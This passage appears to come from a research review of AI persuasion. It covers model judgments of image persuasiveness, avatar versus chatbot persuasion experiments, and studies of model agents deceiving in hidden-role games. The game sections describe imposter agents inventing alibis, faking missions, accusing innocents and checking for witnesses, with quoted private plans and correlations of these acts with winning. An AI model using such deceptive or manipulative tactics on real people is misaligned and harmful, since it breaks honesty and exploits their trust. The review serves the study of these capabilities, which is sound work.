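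People disagreed so much about these images that no model could have predicted every rating well. Park (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, sorted the ratings into low, middle and high and found that agreement among the four raters was 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How well GPT-5 judges images

Park therefore tested models on the clearest cases, the 562 images that all four raters had scored low (0 to 2) or all four had scored high (8 to 10). These make up about 2% of the dataset. Given an image and its message, a model had to classify the image's persuasiveness as high or low.

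GPT-5 gave the right answer 69.6% of the time (accuracy). It found 98.9% of the persuasive images (recall), but only 51.0% of the images it called persuasive were persuasive according to the raters (precision). Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), was 67.3.

For every 100 images in this test, the results look roughly like this:

| | GPT-5 said persuasive | GPT-5 said unpersuasive |
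|---|---|---|
| Raters found it persuasive (32) | 31 | fewer than 1 |
| Raters found it unpersuasive (68) | 30 | 38 |

GPT-5 judged 61 images persuasive, and 51% of them were, compared with 32% of all images in the set. This makes it of some use for finding persuasive images, even though its overall accuracy was barely better than the 68% that a program would get by calling every image unpersuasive.

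Precision also depends on the proportion of persuasive images in the set. GPT-5 wrongly judged 44% of the unpersuasive images to be persuasive. If the set had contained equal numbers of persuasive and unpersuasive images, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 69%.

The other models in the main comparison had the same bias and were less accurate:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
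|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 51.0% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9% | 46.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.1% | 44.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 40.5% | 89.9% |

Part of the explanation is that the models put too much weight on some features. Images that showed the main object in the message were more likely to persuade people, and the models' ratings reflected this. But the models also tended to rate unpersuasive images as persuasive if they contained that object. Seeing a person in the picture influenced the models more than it influenced the raters.

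The bias might come partly from where the models set their threshold for approving an image. Park found that telling them about one feature, and adding that it was only one consideration, reduced the share of unpersuasive images they approved. Across the four models, the share fell by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the feature. Asking the models to think step by step raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 55.0% to 68.1% but lowered Gemma 3's from 63.9% to 51.3%.

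### Mistaking relevance for persuasiveness

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) examined the reasons models give when judging whether an image is persuasive. It tested four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Phi-3.5-Vision, Gemma-3-4B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. The models often judged an image persuasive because it showed something related to the message. For the message "Make coffee at home", one image showed a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine. The model called the image persuasive because of the machine, but the human raters hadn't found it persuasive.

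The researchers used AI-generated PVP images on which most raters agreed, about half of them persuasive and half unpersuasive. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each kind, so guessing scores 50%. Before any training, the four models scored between 50.6% and 65.2%. Asking for an explanation before the answer lowered the scores of three of them.

Training on only the correct answers made the models better at predicting the ratings but did not teach them to reason about those ratings. The trained models scored 72.1% to 74.6%, but their scores fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points when the researchers asked them to explain their reasoning before answering.

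Lee and colleagues also trained models on explanations written by larger models, many of which weighed evidence for and against the image. These models scored similarly (72.5% to 75.7%) and could now explain their answers without losing accuracy. The researchers then checked whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they matched both the image and the model's decision.

On average, 79.3% of the trained models' explanations described what was really in the image, compared with 61.5% for the untrained models. The trained models' explanations also supported the final answer more often. But when the researchers edited each image to weaken the evidence that the explanation had cited, the trained models became less confident in their answers less often than the untrained ones did. Training had therefore made the models better at predicting and at describing the image, but their decisions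 depended less on the details they cited.

The third check is imperfect, since human reviewers judged that only about three-quarters of the edits had changed the image's persuasiveness as intended. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about a model's explanation of why a picture works. A persuader trying to improve a picture that had failed might find that fixing the detail named in the explanation makes no difference.

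### From judging an image to persuading someone with it

A model's ability to judge images may not match its ability to produce persuasive ones. The PVP ratings give some direct evidence about the second ability, because GPT-4o wrote the prompts for the DALL·E images, and raters found these slightly more persuasive than the images from Google. AI-generated pictures can therefore do about as well as pictures from a web search, at least when people rate their own motivation. But the system didn't tailor the images to particular viewers or choose them in response to anything a viewer did.

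Kim and colleagues also had models write image descriptions tailored to each viewer's psychological profile. The trained version of Llama did best, with an average score of 4.77 out of 10, compared with 4.45 for GPT-4o. These scores came from the automated evaluator whose predictions correlated at only 0.25 with people's ratings. Nobody showed the viewers pictures made from the descriptions, so the experiment didn't test whether tailoring an image makes it more persuasive.

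Even the human ratings measure stated motivation, and the researchers didn't follow up on what people did. Some of the ratings may reflect existing agreement. People who already practised the behaviour rated the images 5.0 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who didn't, although only the second group had anything to change.

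## Keeping up a false story in games that agents play by sight

Models are poor at detecting other people's lies from video, but sight could still help them keep their own lies consistent with events. Researchers test this with hidden-role games such as Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) traces Werewolf, also called Mafia, to Dimitry Davidoff in 1986.

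In these games, some players have to lie to win, so researchers don't need to coax a model into lying. Unlike most real conversations, the games also leave a record of every movement and event, which researchers can compare with a player's account.

Most studies of models have used text versions of these games, in which an agent reads a description of its surroundings. Two studies added images. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined which deceptive acts were associated with winning. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents' statements matched what they had seen and done. All the players in both studies were models.

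### Eight agents in a 3D game

Ahn's team rebuilt the video game Among Us inside Minecraft. Six agents are crewmates and two are imposters. The crewmates complete short missions at fixed places while the imposters try to kill them unseen. Nobody can talk during this phase. When a player reports a body or presses an emergency button, the living players meet, speak up to three times each and vote on whom to eject.

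The crewmates win by finishing all their missions or ejecting both imposters. The imposters win once the surviving crewmates no longer outnumber them, or if the match runs past 200 steps.

Two of the researchers read the logs of 48 matches and defined 23 deceptive acts. Eleven are physical, such as pretending to do a mission or checking for witnesses before a kill, and twelve are verbal, such as inventing an alibi or accusing an innocent player. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then labelled the matches in the main experiments. Its chance-corrected agreement with a human annotator was 0.71, compared with 0.79 between two human annotators.

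The model that labelled physical acts could read the private notes that imposters write about the purpose of each action, such as "I will fake a mission to blend in and avoid suspicion." A model that spells out its intentions may therefore get more labels than one that behaves the same way but writes less.

In one match, the imposters adapted their strategy to events. After the first kill, the group ejected an innocent player. The imposters then wrote in their private plans that another kill could lose them the game, and they held back for eight steps while pretending to work. After the second kill, one imposter admitted that being near two bodies looked bad, then gave an alibi that the other imposter confirmed. The group ejected the player who had reported the body, and the imposters won. Ahn and colleagues picked this match as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such adaptation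 is.

Weaker models made basic mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B called off one kill because it mistakenly identified two witnesses who weren't in the game. In another match, after a player said Qwen's character was dead, the model objected, "I am James, I am the Imposter".

### What happened without full sight

The researchers varied how much the imposters could perceive. In the standard version, imposters receive first-person images and a text list of every player's position, including those out of view. In the first-person version, they receive images and the positions of only the players they can currently see, and the software doesn't track anyone who leaves their view.

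Imposters with only first-person sight made no kills in 10 games, five with GPT-4.1-mini and five with Qwen3.6-27B. They rarely had a target in view, and when they did, they often lost it on the way. Qwen still won one of these games because time ran out. Further tests with GPT-4.1-mini show that images and position tracking both mattered:

| What the imposters received | Kills per game | Games won out of 5 |
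|---|---|---|
| Images and all players' positions | 3.0 | 2 |
| Images and positions within 36 blocks | 2.0 | 0 |
| All players' positions, no images | 0.2 | 0 |
| First-person sight only | 0 | 0 |

Five games are too few to compare win rates, since the difference between two wins and none could easily be due to chance. The difference in kills is much clearer. The imposters made one kill in five games with full text tracking but no images, and 15 when they also had images.

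The researchers built the imposters to look around for witnesses before each kill, and this check became unreliable without images. A differently designed agent might have managed without them by working out from the list of positions whether anyone was nearby.

The test also provides little evidence on whether sight makes a lie more believable, because it mainly measured whether imposters could kill without being noticed. The five first-person games with GPT-4.1-mini had no bodies to report and no meetings, so the imposters never had to explain themselves.

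### Which deceptive acts went with winning

The remaining matches used the standard version. In the first 192, GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B played every role, and the researchers tried 16 designs for the imposters and two for the crewmates. The designs differed in memory, planning, whether the agent reviewed each meeting afterwards, and whether its instructions included deception tactics.

The imposters won 87 matches (45%). Planning ahead and reviewing meetings were each associated with a win rate about 9 percentage points higher, but differences of this size could be due to chance. The crewmates won the other 105 matches, 98 by finishing their missions and seven by ejecting both imposters. The result therefore depended mostly on whether the crewmates finished their missions before the imposters killed too many of them.

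A further 1,152 matches compared 12 models. Each model played the imposters against every model, including itself, with four combinations of designs and two matches per combination. Gemini 3 Flash was the best imposter and won 70.8% of its matches in that role. The two worst, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, won 36.5%. The researchers labelled the deceptive acts in the 576 matches in which the three best and three worst models played the imposters.

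They then calculated the correlation between how often an act occurred in a match and whether the imposters won.

| Act | Times in the 192 matches | Correlation with winning, 192 matches | Correlation with winning, 576 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for witnesses before a kill | 618 | +0.434 | +0.241 |
| Leaving the scene after a kill | 352 | +0.414 | +0.370 |
| Leaving a body unreported | 187 | +0.270 | +0.197 |
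| Turning a target's words against them | 286 | +0.210 | +0.132 |
| Accusing an innocent player | 1,610 | +0.164 | +0.114 |
| Inventing an alibi | 692 | −0.017 | +0.036 |
| Faking a mission | 2,194 | −0.070 | +0.169 |
| Claiming to be honest | 19 | −0.139 | −0.059 |

The 95% margin of error is about 0.14 for the smaller set and 0.08 for the larger one. Invented alibis had no detectable relationship with winning in either set. Phrases such as "trust me" had a slightly negative relationship with winning, but the imposters used them only 19 times in 192 matches, and the result is within the margin of error.

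The physical acts had the strongest correlations with winning, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal behaviour contributed more than talk. The rules of the game explain part of the correlation. Each kill brings the imposters closer to winning, and only an imposter that kills can check for witnesses beforehand or flee afterwards, so these acts would correlate with winning even if they fooled nobody.

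The verbal results have the opposite problem. Imposters use alibis most when they are already under suspicion and more likely to lose, so alibis could help them and still show no correlation with winning.

### Faked missions and general skill

Across the six models in the study, the number of faked missions correlated with win rate at +0.72. The three best imposters faked an average of 12.64 missions per match, and the three worst faked 1.91. This seems to suggest that models succeed as imposters by imitating ordinary behaviour.

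But with only six models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.97. Selecting only the best and worst models also tends to exaggerate a correlation. Two of the three best were closely related Gemini models, which faked 15 to 18 missions per match. The third, Kimi-K2.5, won 66.7% of its matches while faking only 3.8 missions per match, and relied more on false statements in meetings. Wandering around to blend in, another form of imitation, had a correlation of −0.62 across the same six models.

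Within individual matches, faking more missions was associated with slightly fewer wins in the first set and slightly more in the second. If faking missions fooled crewmates, it should have been associated with more wins in both sets.

General skill is a simpler explanation for many of these results. Models that did well as imposters also tended to do well as crewmates (correlation +0.71 across the 12 models), although crewmates have no need to deceive. A model that navigates well and keeps track of the game will probably win more in either role and also have more chances to fake missions or slip away from a body. The researchers acknowledge that some of the acts may reflect competent play more than deception.

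The ablations in this study removed whole components, such as images or planning, so they can't show what any single deceptive act contributed.

### How QUACK checks a statement

Yuan and colleagues looked more closely at what agents say. In their game, five honest crew members and one imposter move around a ten-room ship. Each agent receives pictures of the map and its current room, along with a text summary of what it can see. It also has a running memory of where it has been and whom it has met. The players discuss each killing in a meeting, as in Among Us.

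To check each statement, GPT-5.5 first breaks it into claims of five types: where someone was, whom the speaker saw, what someone was doing, whom the speaker suspects and whom the speaker defends. Ordinary code then looks up each factual claim in the game's log and labels it true, false, wrong room, near miss or uncheckable.

For example, an imposter defended itself in a meeting by saying "I passed Security after that and Eve was alive there around tick 12." (A tick is one time step.) This contains two claims, one about the speaker's location and one about seeing Eve. To test the second claim, the code uses the log around tick 12 to check whether the speaker could have seen Eve alive in Security. Eve was already dead, so that claim is false.

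The imposter then asked why it would admit to having been in Security if it had killed Eve there. This argument may have been the most persuasive part of its defence, but the log can't show whether it was convincing.

The checker seems accurate. A person reviewed 200 claims and found one error in how the checker had extracted or judged them. In a separate sample of 20 statements, the checker found 220 of the 223 claims that a person had listed.

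### Honest mistakes and crude lies

The researchers ran 270 games with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In some games one model played every role, and in others one model played the crew and another played the imposter.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew: false claims about places and sightings | 11.5% | 17.3% | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Crew: unsupported accusations | 9.6% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
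| Imposter: false claims of any checkable type | 19.8% | 24.5% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| Imposter: games won | 13.3% | 32.2% | 27.8% | 24.4% |

The results show that honest players got an average of 15.1% of their checkable statements about places and sightings wrong, although the paper's abstract attributes this figure to the strongest agent. These players had no reason to lie, so the false statements were mistakes. For example, one crew member described seeing Diana alive in Security and then leaving for another room, although Diana had already died. This error rate suggests that these models would also struggle to keep a false story consistent with events.

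Accusers based 45.0% of their accusations on something they had observed, and 43.4% followed another player's accusation of the same person in that meeting. The remaining 11.5% had neither support. In one case, a crew member said it hadn't seen anyone, but still named Bob as the most suspicious player because of his route and timing.

The imposters told lies that were easy to disprove from the log, which the researchers call "deception collapse". They measure it with a sophistication score:

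sophistication = near misses / (near misses + false claims)

The average was 1.3%, so nearly all the lies were plainly false. However, the score covers only one kind of subtle lie, the near miss. This is a claim about duration that was true only briefly, such as saying "I was there the whole time" after a short visit. A true statement that leaves out the important part counts as true, even if the imposter meant it to mislead. The imposters' instructions recommended mixing real information with omissions, so some of their best deception may be among the 62.6% of their claims that were true.

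The way games were counted may also have distorted the averages. When Claude played every role, 38.8% of the imposter's checkable claims were true and 11.2% were false. The other 50% would have to be near misses and wrong rooms, but when Claude played the imposter against a GPT-5.5 crew, the true and false shares added up to 100%. Games in which the imposter made no checkable claims may have counted as zero for both shares. If so, the overall share of false claims is closer to 26% than 22.1%. Claude's low error rate as an honest player may have the same cause, since its crews also had the lowest share of true claims.

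### Whether images kept the account straight

QUACK includes one direct test of whether sight makes a model's statements more accurate. In 30 games with GPT-5.5 in every role, 12.4% of the crew's claims about places and sightings were false. When the researchers removed the images and kept the text summary, the share rose to 17.4%. Sight may therefore help a model give a consistent account.

The difference between games with and without images is not very certain. With images, 12.4% of claims were false (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 15.9%). Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model that extracted the claims raised this share to 21.4% in the same games, a larger change than removing the images made.

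The text summary also described everything in the agent's current room, so the images mostly added a map of the ship. Making agents rely on pictures to know who was present would be a better test of visual grounding. The comparison covers honest players' mistakes, but the researchers don't report whether imposters told more or fewer lies without images, or whether the crew believed them more often.

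### Other agents as an audience

How credible a lie is depends on the listener, and none of the listeners in these two studies was a person. QUACK's log shows that a claim was false, but the players in the meeting couldn't consult it. If nobody else had been near Security, the false sighting of Eve might have sounded reasonable to them.

When an imposter told a checkable lie in a meeting, the group ejected it 75.2% of the time. The researchers don't give the rate for meetings in which the imposter told no such lie, so it's unclear whether the lies led to the ejections or the group caught the imposter for other reasons.

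Models may be easier to fool than people in some ways. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) found that in Avalon, another hidden-role game, honest agents running on the largest Llama 3.1 model often went along with their opponents' requests. An opponent could get into the party just by writing "I should be in the party". But models also have advantages over human listeners, who have to remember what everyone said. QUACK's agents receive transcripts of earlier meetings, which makes it easier to notice a changed story.

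Success also depended on which model agents were being deceived. In the Minecraft game, when GPT-4.1-mini played both sides, changing the crewmates' memory and planning cut the imposters' win rate from 60% to 25%. If redesigning agents that run on the same model makes that much difference, results with models can't be applied directly to people. *Hidden in Plain Text* adds that most model-only games have fixed timing, which makes them hard to compare with games between people.

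*MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can see the people it plays Werewolf with. It classifies each person's expression and tone of voice, estimates who suspects whom, and chooses statements that should lower suspicion of itself. The paper reports that the agent played better than earlier ones, both in simulations and with people. Because the agent combines sight with an adaptive strategy, the overall result doesn't show how much reading faces contributed.

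A later agent, from *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), also appears as a talking avatar. The researchers trained it to work out other players' roles from evidence in the game, then tested it against a standard agent in 50 games on each side, with no human players. As a villager, it won 52% of games, compared with 24% for the standard agent playing against itself. As a werewolf, the side that has to deceive, it won 88% compared with 76%, but this 12-point gain is smaller than its margin of error of about 15 points. *CaM-Wolf* also reports that the agent improved interaction with human players, but either its ability to see them or its visible face could be responsible.

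### The Avalon games with people

The Avalon study is the closest test with a human audience, although it tested honest agents that communicated by text. In the game, six players discuss and vote on who should go on each of a series of quests. Four players are good and want the quests to succeed, and two are evil and can secretly sabotage them, so the good players need to work out whom to trust.

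Rahimirad and colleagues built an agent called GRAIL, which separates working out who is evil from talking about it. A statistical model estimates each player's probability of being evil from votes and quest results, given that exactly two players are evil. A language model reads the chat and judges whether each player seems more or less suspicious than before. That judgment changes the player's starting probability from 0.5 to 0.5 + β or 0.5 − β, where β is small early in the game and grows later. The language model then writes messages based on the updated estimates.

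Forty-four people took part. In each game, two people played the evil side, and one person and three copies of an agent played the good side. The researchers didn't tell participants that some players were AI. Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games (67%), and teams with OpenAI's o4-mini won 4 of 15 (27%). The difference is large but narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

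Participants also rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful to the good team than those of the human good player. This gives some support to the idea that people can find a model's contributions useful in a game about trust. But the ratings don't cleanly measure credibility, because the ratings of human players came from evil players, who already knew that everyone except their partner was good. Only the one human on the good side had to decide whether to believe the agents.

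The researchers also infer that people are better at deception than model agents, because GRAIL's estimates of who was evil became very confident against other agents but stayed less certain against people. This inference is plausible but indirect. The estimates depend heavily on votes and quest results, so people may have been harder to identify because of how they played, not because they lied more convincingly. The researchers caution that good and evil agents received different instructions, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

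Even as an honest player, GRAIL had trouble persuading people. The researchers say it often made good decisions but failed to explain its reasoning convincingly. When several copies played on the same team, they also tended to repeat one another, which made them easy for people to recognise as AI.

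## Avatars and voices compared with text chatbots

Some of the game-playing agents had a visible face, but the games don't show whether a face makes a model more convincing. The main direct test comes from MIT, where some people talked to an avatar and others typed to a chatbot. The avatars did better on a mock shopping task. A smaller study from the same lab found no detectable difference between text, voice and avatar. Research on human speakers suggests that speech and video are at most slightly more persuasive than text.

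The avatars in both MIT studies talked to people without watching them, so the results concern embodiment and not visual grounding.

### The MIT experiment

*Whale You Go Green?*, a study from the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned 576 US participants to talk to one of four avatars, type to a text chatbot or have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Each group had 94 to 100 people. The conversations were about packaging and sustainable consumption and had to last at least five minutes.

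Before and after the conversation, participants did a mock shopping task in which they didn't buy or receive anything. They picked one product from each of four pairs (fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap), with prices matched within each pair. One product in each pair had less packaging, and a participant's score was the number of times they picked it, from 0 to 4.

Comparing the chatbot with the "generic avatar", an unnamed woman, is the closest test of embodiment. Both were ordinary, unnamed characters with parallel instructions, the same facts about packaging and the same short-reply format. The other three avatars also had their own personas and ways of persuading, so their advantage over the chatbot could come from what they said.

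Even the generic avatar had a face and a voice, unlike the chatbot, and participants spoke to it instead of typing. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The face was apparently a still picture, since the paper describes the images as static. The underlying language model may have differed too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, but the spoken conversations ran through the voice company ElevenLabs, and the paper doesn't name the model behind them.

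### What people chose

| | Extra sustainable choices, compared with no conversation | Extra sustainable choices, compared with the chatbot | Attitude, compared with no conversation | Credibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | +0.49 | +0.51 | +0.36 | 5.32 |
| Thunberg | +0.61 | +0.60 | +0.22 | 4.74 |
| Watson | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.14 | 5.00 |
| Generic avatar | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.06 | 4.69 |
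| Text chatbot | 0.00 | – | −0.05 | 4.69 |

Each person made four choices in the shopping task. With each of the four avatars, people picked the product with less packaging more often than people who used the chatbot, by an average of 0.40 to 0.60 of a choice. For the generic avatar, the difference was about 10 percentage points, or 0.40 of a choice, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.67, so the true effect could be quite small. The four avatars did not differ detectably from one another, which suggests that a famous face wasn't necessary.

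Repeating the task also changed people's choices. People who had no conversation still picked 0.57 more sustainable products the second time, a larger change than the 0.40 that the generic avatar added.

The chatbot's result is surprising because people who typed to it did no better than people who had no conversation, while text chatbots have changed attitudes and behaviour in much larger trials. This chatbot may have been unusually weak. Its instructions let it make one comparison about refills and give other figures only if the user asked. An automated classifier, which the researchers did not validate against human judgement, labelled 84% of the chatbot's text segments as encouraging reflection, for example by asking about the user's habits. The avatars had the same limits on facts, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would do better than a chatbot that argued its case.

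The task also came straight after a conversation about packaging, so participants could probably guess which products the researchers hoped they would choose. The same was true for the chatbot group, but people may feel more pressure to please someone they have just spoken to. The researchers acknowledge that a spoken conversation could have strengthened such effects. They also argue that choices between concrete products are better evidence than statements about values, and cite research in which simulated choices closely matched real ones. Their argument is reasonable, though the sustainable products in this task cost nothing extra.

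### Attitudes, credibility and donations

The researchers measured attitudes to green consumption with six questions on a seven-point scale. Only the whale produced a detectable improvement over no conversation (0.36 points). The Thunberg and Watson avatars beat the chatbot, partly because the chatbot group scored slightly below the group with no conversation. The generic avatar did not beat the chatbot or no conversation.

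The whale's advantage may have come from its story, a first-person account of changes to its Arctic home. The classifier found this kind of personal testimony in 55% of the whale's text segments, compared with 2 to 23% for the other agents. In written feedback, 22 of the 97 people in the whale group mentioned affected animals, ecosystems or the animal's point of view. A text chatbot could tell the same story, but the experiment did not test a text version of the whale.

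The generic avatar and the chatbot both averaged 4.69 out of 7 for credibility, on a scale that combined 15 questions about attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise. The avatar should have scored higher if a face and a voice persuade by raising credibility.

The researchers also estimated how much of each avatar's advantage was linked to credibility. They multiplied the avatar's credibility lead over the chatbot by the number of extra sustainable choices associated with each point of credibility. For the whale, this came to 0.125 of a choice, about a quarter of its advantage. For the Thunberg avatar, which had the largest advantage, it came to 0.005 of a choice.

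Even the whale's result may not mean that credibility caused the choices. Participants rated credibility after the conversation, along with the other outcomes, so some may have rated the whale more highly because it had already persuaded them. It is also hard to know what participants meant when they rated a whale's expertise.

None of the agents had a detectable effect on the share of a study bonus that participants said they would give to a climate cause. The groups differed from the no-conversation group by between −2.3 and +1.4 percentage points. The agents also had no detectable effect on willingness to share climate information or support for climate policies. The avatars therefore affected a choice that was closely related to the conversation and involved no money, but had no detectable effect on a pledge to give money up.

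### The follow-up after two months

About half of the participants (287) returned roughly two months later and repeated the shopping task before any new conversation. The whale group picked 0.66 more sustainable products than the no-conversation group (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.10). The generic avatar group picked 0.26 more (−0.24 to 0.76), so it is unclear from this study whether the effect of embodiment lasted. No group had detectably better attitudes than the no-conversation group.

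The whale's result doesn't clearly show a lasting effect, because the researchers held another session with the same agents between the first conversation and the follow-up. A software fault left few complete records of that session. Among people who returned, the whale group's average score rose from 2.86 just after the first conversation to 3.24 at the follow-up. If the effect of one conversation had been fading, the score should have fallen, so a further conversation or more practice may have contributed. The whale also didn't clearly outperform the other avatars. Its average was 0.33 of a choice higher than theirs, with an interval that just includes zero.

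### Talking to a future self

*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a model that plays the user, 30 years older. The 92 participants described their lives and hopes and uploaded a photo, which the system aged. One group typed to their future self. Another spoke with it and heard a clone of their own voice. A third also saw the aged face move in time with the speech. A control group talked to a neutral voice that didn't play their future self. All four versions ran on Claude 4, so the comparison is better controlled in this respect than the MIT shopping experiment.

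The main outcome was how connected people felt to their future selves. The first two rows show how far each version raised questionnaire scores above the control group's.

| | Text | Voice | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to future self | +0.60 | +0.76 | +0.74 |
| Vividness of future self | +0.86 | +0.88 | +1.08 |
| Rated realism | 5.71 | 5.55 | 5.41 |

All three versions scored higher than the control on connection and vividness, but they did not differ detectably from one another. Participants also did not rate any version as detectably more persuasive. A personalised text conversation therefore scored higher on connection and vividness than an impersonal voice, although the two also differed in content.

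These results don't contradict the shopping experiment. The generic avatar's advantage over the chatbot there was about 0.4 standard deviations, and this study, with 23 people in each group, had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of that size. The text and voice versions also displayed the aged portrait, so every participant who met their future self saw a face. The outcomes were feelings about the future, and nobody asked participants to buy or do anything.

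Albrecht and colleagues conclude that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than its form. They base this partly on a correlation of 0.39 between how persuasive people found the conversation and how much their connection to their future self grew. But feeling a bigger change may have led people to rate the conversation as more persuasive.

The form did affect what people discussed. About 53% of messages in the text version were about careers and business. Reflection on life and the future made up 19% of messages in the text version, 26% in the voice version and 31% in the avatar version. A voice or face can therefore change the content of a conversation as well as how people receive it.

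### Other tests of spoken models

Other studies show that spoken models can persuade, but they don't make a fair comparison with text. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a model about feminism. Their opinions moved towards whichever side the model took, and further when it argued for feminism. Even a version without an assigned side shifted opinions in favour of feminism. Neither this experiment nor tests of automated phone scams included a text group.

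*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that a model changed opinions more than control conversations did, both in text (32 people) and in audio (24 people). The groups were small and separate, and the audio group could also read the model's arguments in a transcript during the conversation.

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o was in text and voice before releasing it. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) classifies the persuasion risk from voice as low and from text as marginally medium. The tests used different methods, so these ratings don't show that text is more persuasive than voice. For text, OpenAI compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. For voice, it measured hypothetical party preferences and compared the model with human speakers. The model's spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of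 the human ones.

*Whale You Go Green?* cites a virtual reality experiment in which giving an agent a visible body made it feel more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks.

### What speech and video add for human speakers

Studies of human speakers can more easily separate the effect of voice from that of face. Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026), in *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, paired people who disagreed about issues such as drug legalisation and randomly assigned them to speak or write. People who spoke moved slightly further towards their partner's position than those who wrote (estimated difference 0.15, probably in standard deviations; 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.25). They also liked their partners more and thought them more competent.

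In the experiment that included video calls, seeing the other person added no detectable benefit over hearing them. People felt slightly less well understood on video than by voice alone, and reported about the same amount of conflict. Poor video quality may have contributed to this result.

Bevis and colleagues then had other people read or listen to some of the conversations. People who listened to the spoken conversations thought they showed more understanding and less conflict than people who read the transcripts did. Listening made no detectable difference for conversations that had originally been typed. This may matter for models, because many voice systems read out text written by a language model. But the listeners were judging other people's conversations, so the experiment didn't test whether a voice would change their own views.

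Video has a clearer advantage when the message is a recording. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested 7,609 Americans using a selection of messages from 72 political and COVID-19 clips. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or received neither.

People who watched a video were more likely to believe that the event it showed had happened. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations in one study and 0.28 in the other, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. The effect on agreement with the message was much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, or about the 53rd and 54th percentiles.

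This advantage is small, but the text also had a small effect. In the first study, reading the transcript changed attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations, and watching the video changed them by about twice as much. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that transcripts are poor persuasive writing, and a proper article might have narrowed the gap. For deception, the effect on belief may matter more than the effect on attitudes, since a scam often depends on convincing someone that an event happened.

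*Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* tested an obesity-prevention programme with Dutch adults. People who received the video version had a lower body mass index and ate fewer calories than the control group, while the text version reduced only calorie intake. Because these results compare each version with the control group, they don't establish that video worked better than text.

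Making a speaker more likeable may not make them more persuasive. In *Listen for a change?*, professional canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people. A two-by-two design varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they practised skilled, non-judgemental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the effects lasted. Listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser, but the story worked just as well without it. If the same is true of models, an avatar that seems warm and attentive could be pleasant to talk to without changing more minds.

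### What could reconcile the results

One likely explanation for the mixed results is that the text chatbots differed in strength. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that how much a model changed attitudes closely tracked the number of factual claims it made, and the models in that study wrote an average of 294 words per reply. In the MIT shopping experiment, the logs work out at about 40 tokens per turn, or roughly 30 words, averaged over the agents and the participants. The experiment therefore compared speech with text that lacked one of its main advantages, that people can read a long, detailed reply faster than a voice can speak it.

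People, by contrast, benefit more from speech than from text. In the experiments by Bevis and colleagues, spoken conversations averaged 616 words and written ones 190, because people speak faster than they type. Word count did not appear to explain the benefits of speech, but models may still gain less from a voice than people do, because a model can produce a page of text almost instantly and reading it aloud takes longer.

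The results may also depend on which outcome is measured. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to act. A voice might therefore help with immediate choices even if text is better at changing opinions. That would fit the result for the generic avatar, which changed shopping choices but not attitudes. The lack of an effect on donations fits less well, unless a voice helps only when the choice costs nothing.

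Attention is another possible explanation. Someone who has to spend five minutes with a text chatbot can type a few words and wait, but a spoken conversation is harder to ignore. If attention explains the shopping result, the advantage might shrink among people already interested in the topic.

A better experiment would change one feature at a time. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) presents a tool that adds an avatar to an existing voice service, such as ChatGPT's, without changing the voice or how the service generates replies. Researchers could compare no avatar, a still avatar and an avatar whose mouth moves with the speech, but nobody has yet used the tool to test whether the avatar makes a difference.

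The conversations could still diverge, because people may speak differently to a face and the model would then answer differently. Hamada and Gu suggest playing the same recorded speech to everyone to isolate the direct effect of the avatar, but then the model could not respond to each person. Measuring the effect of the voice would also require a text group with the same model and instructions, and ideally a second text group with no limit on the length of the model's replies.

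## Models that choose a persuasive strategy from their picture of the listener

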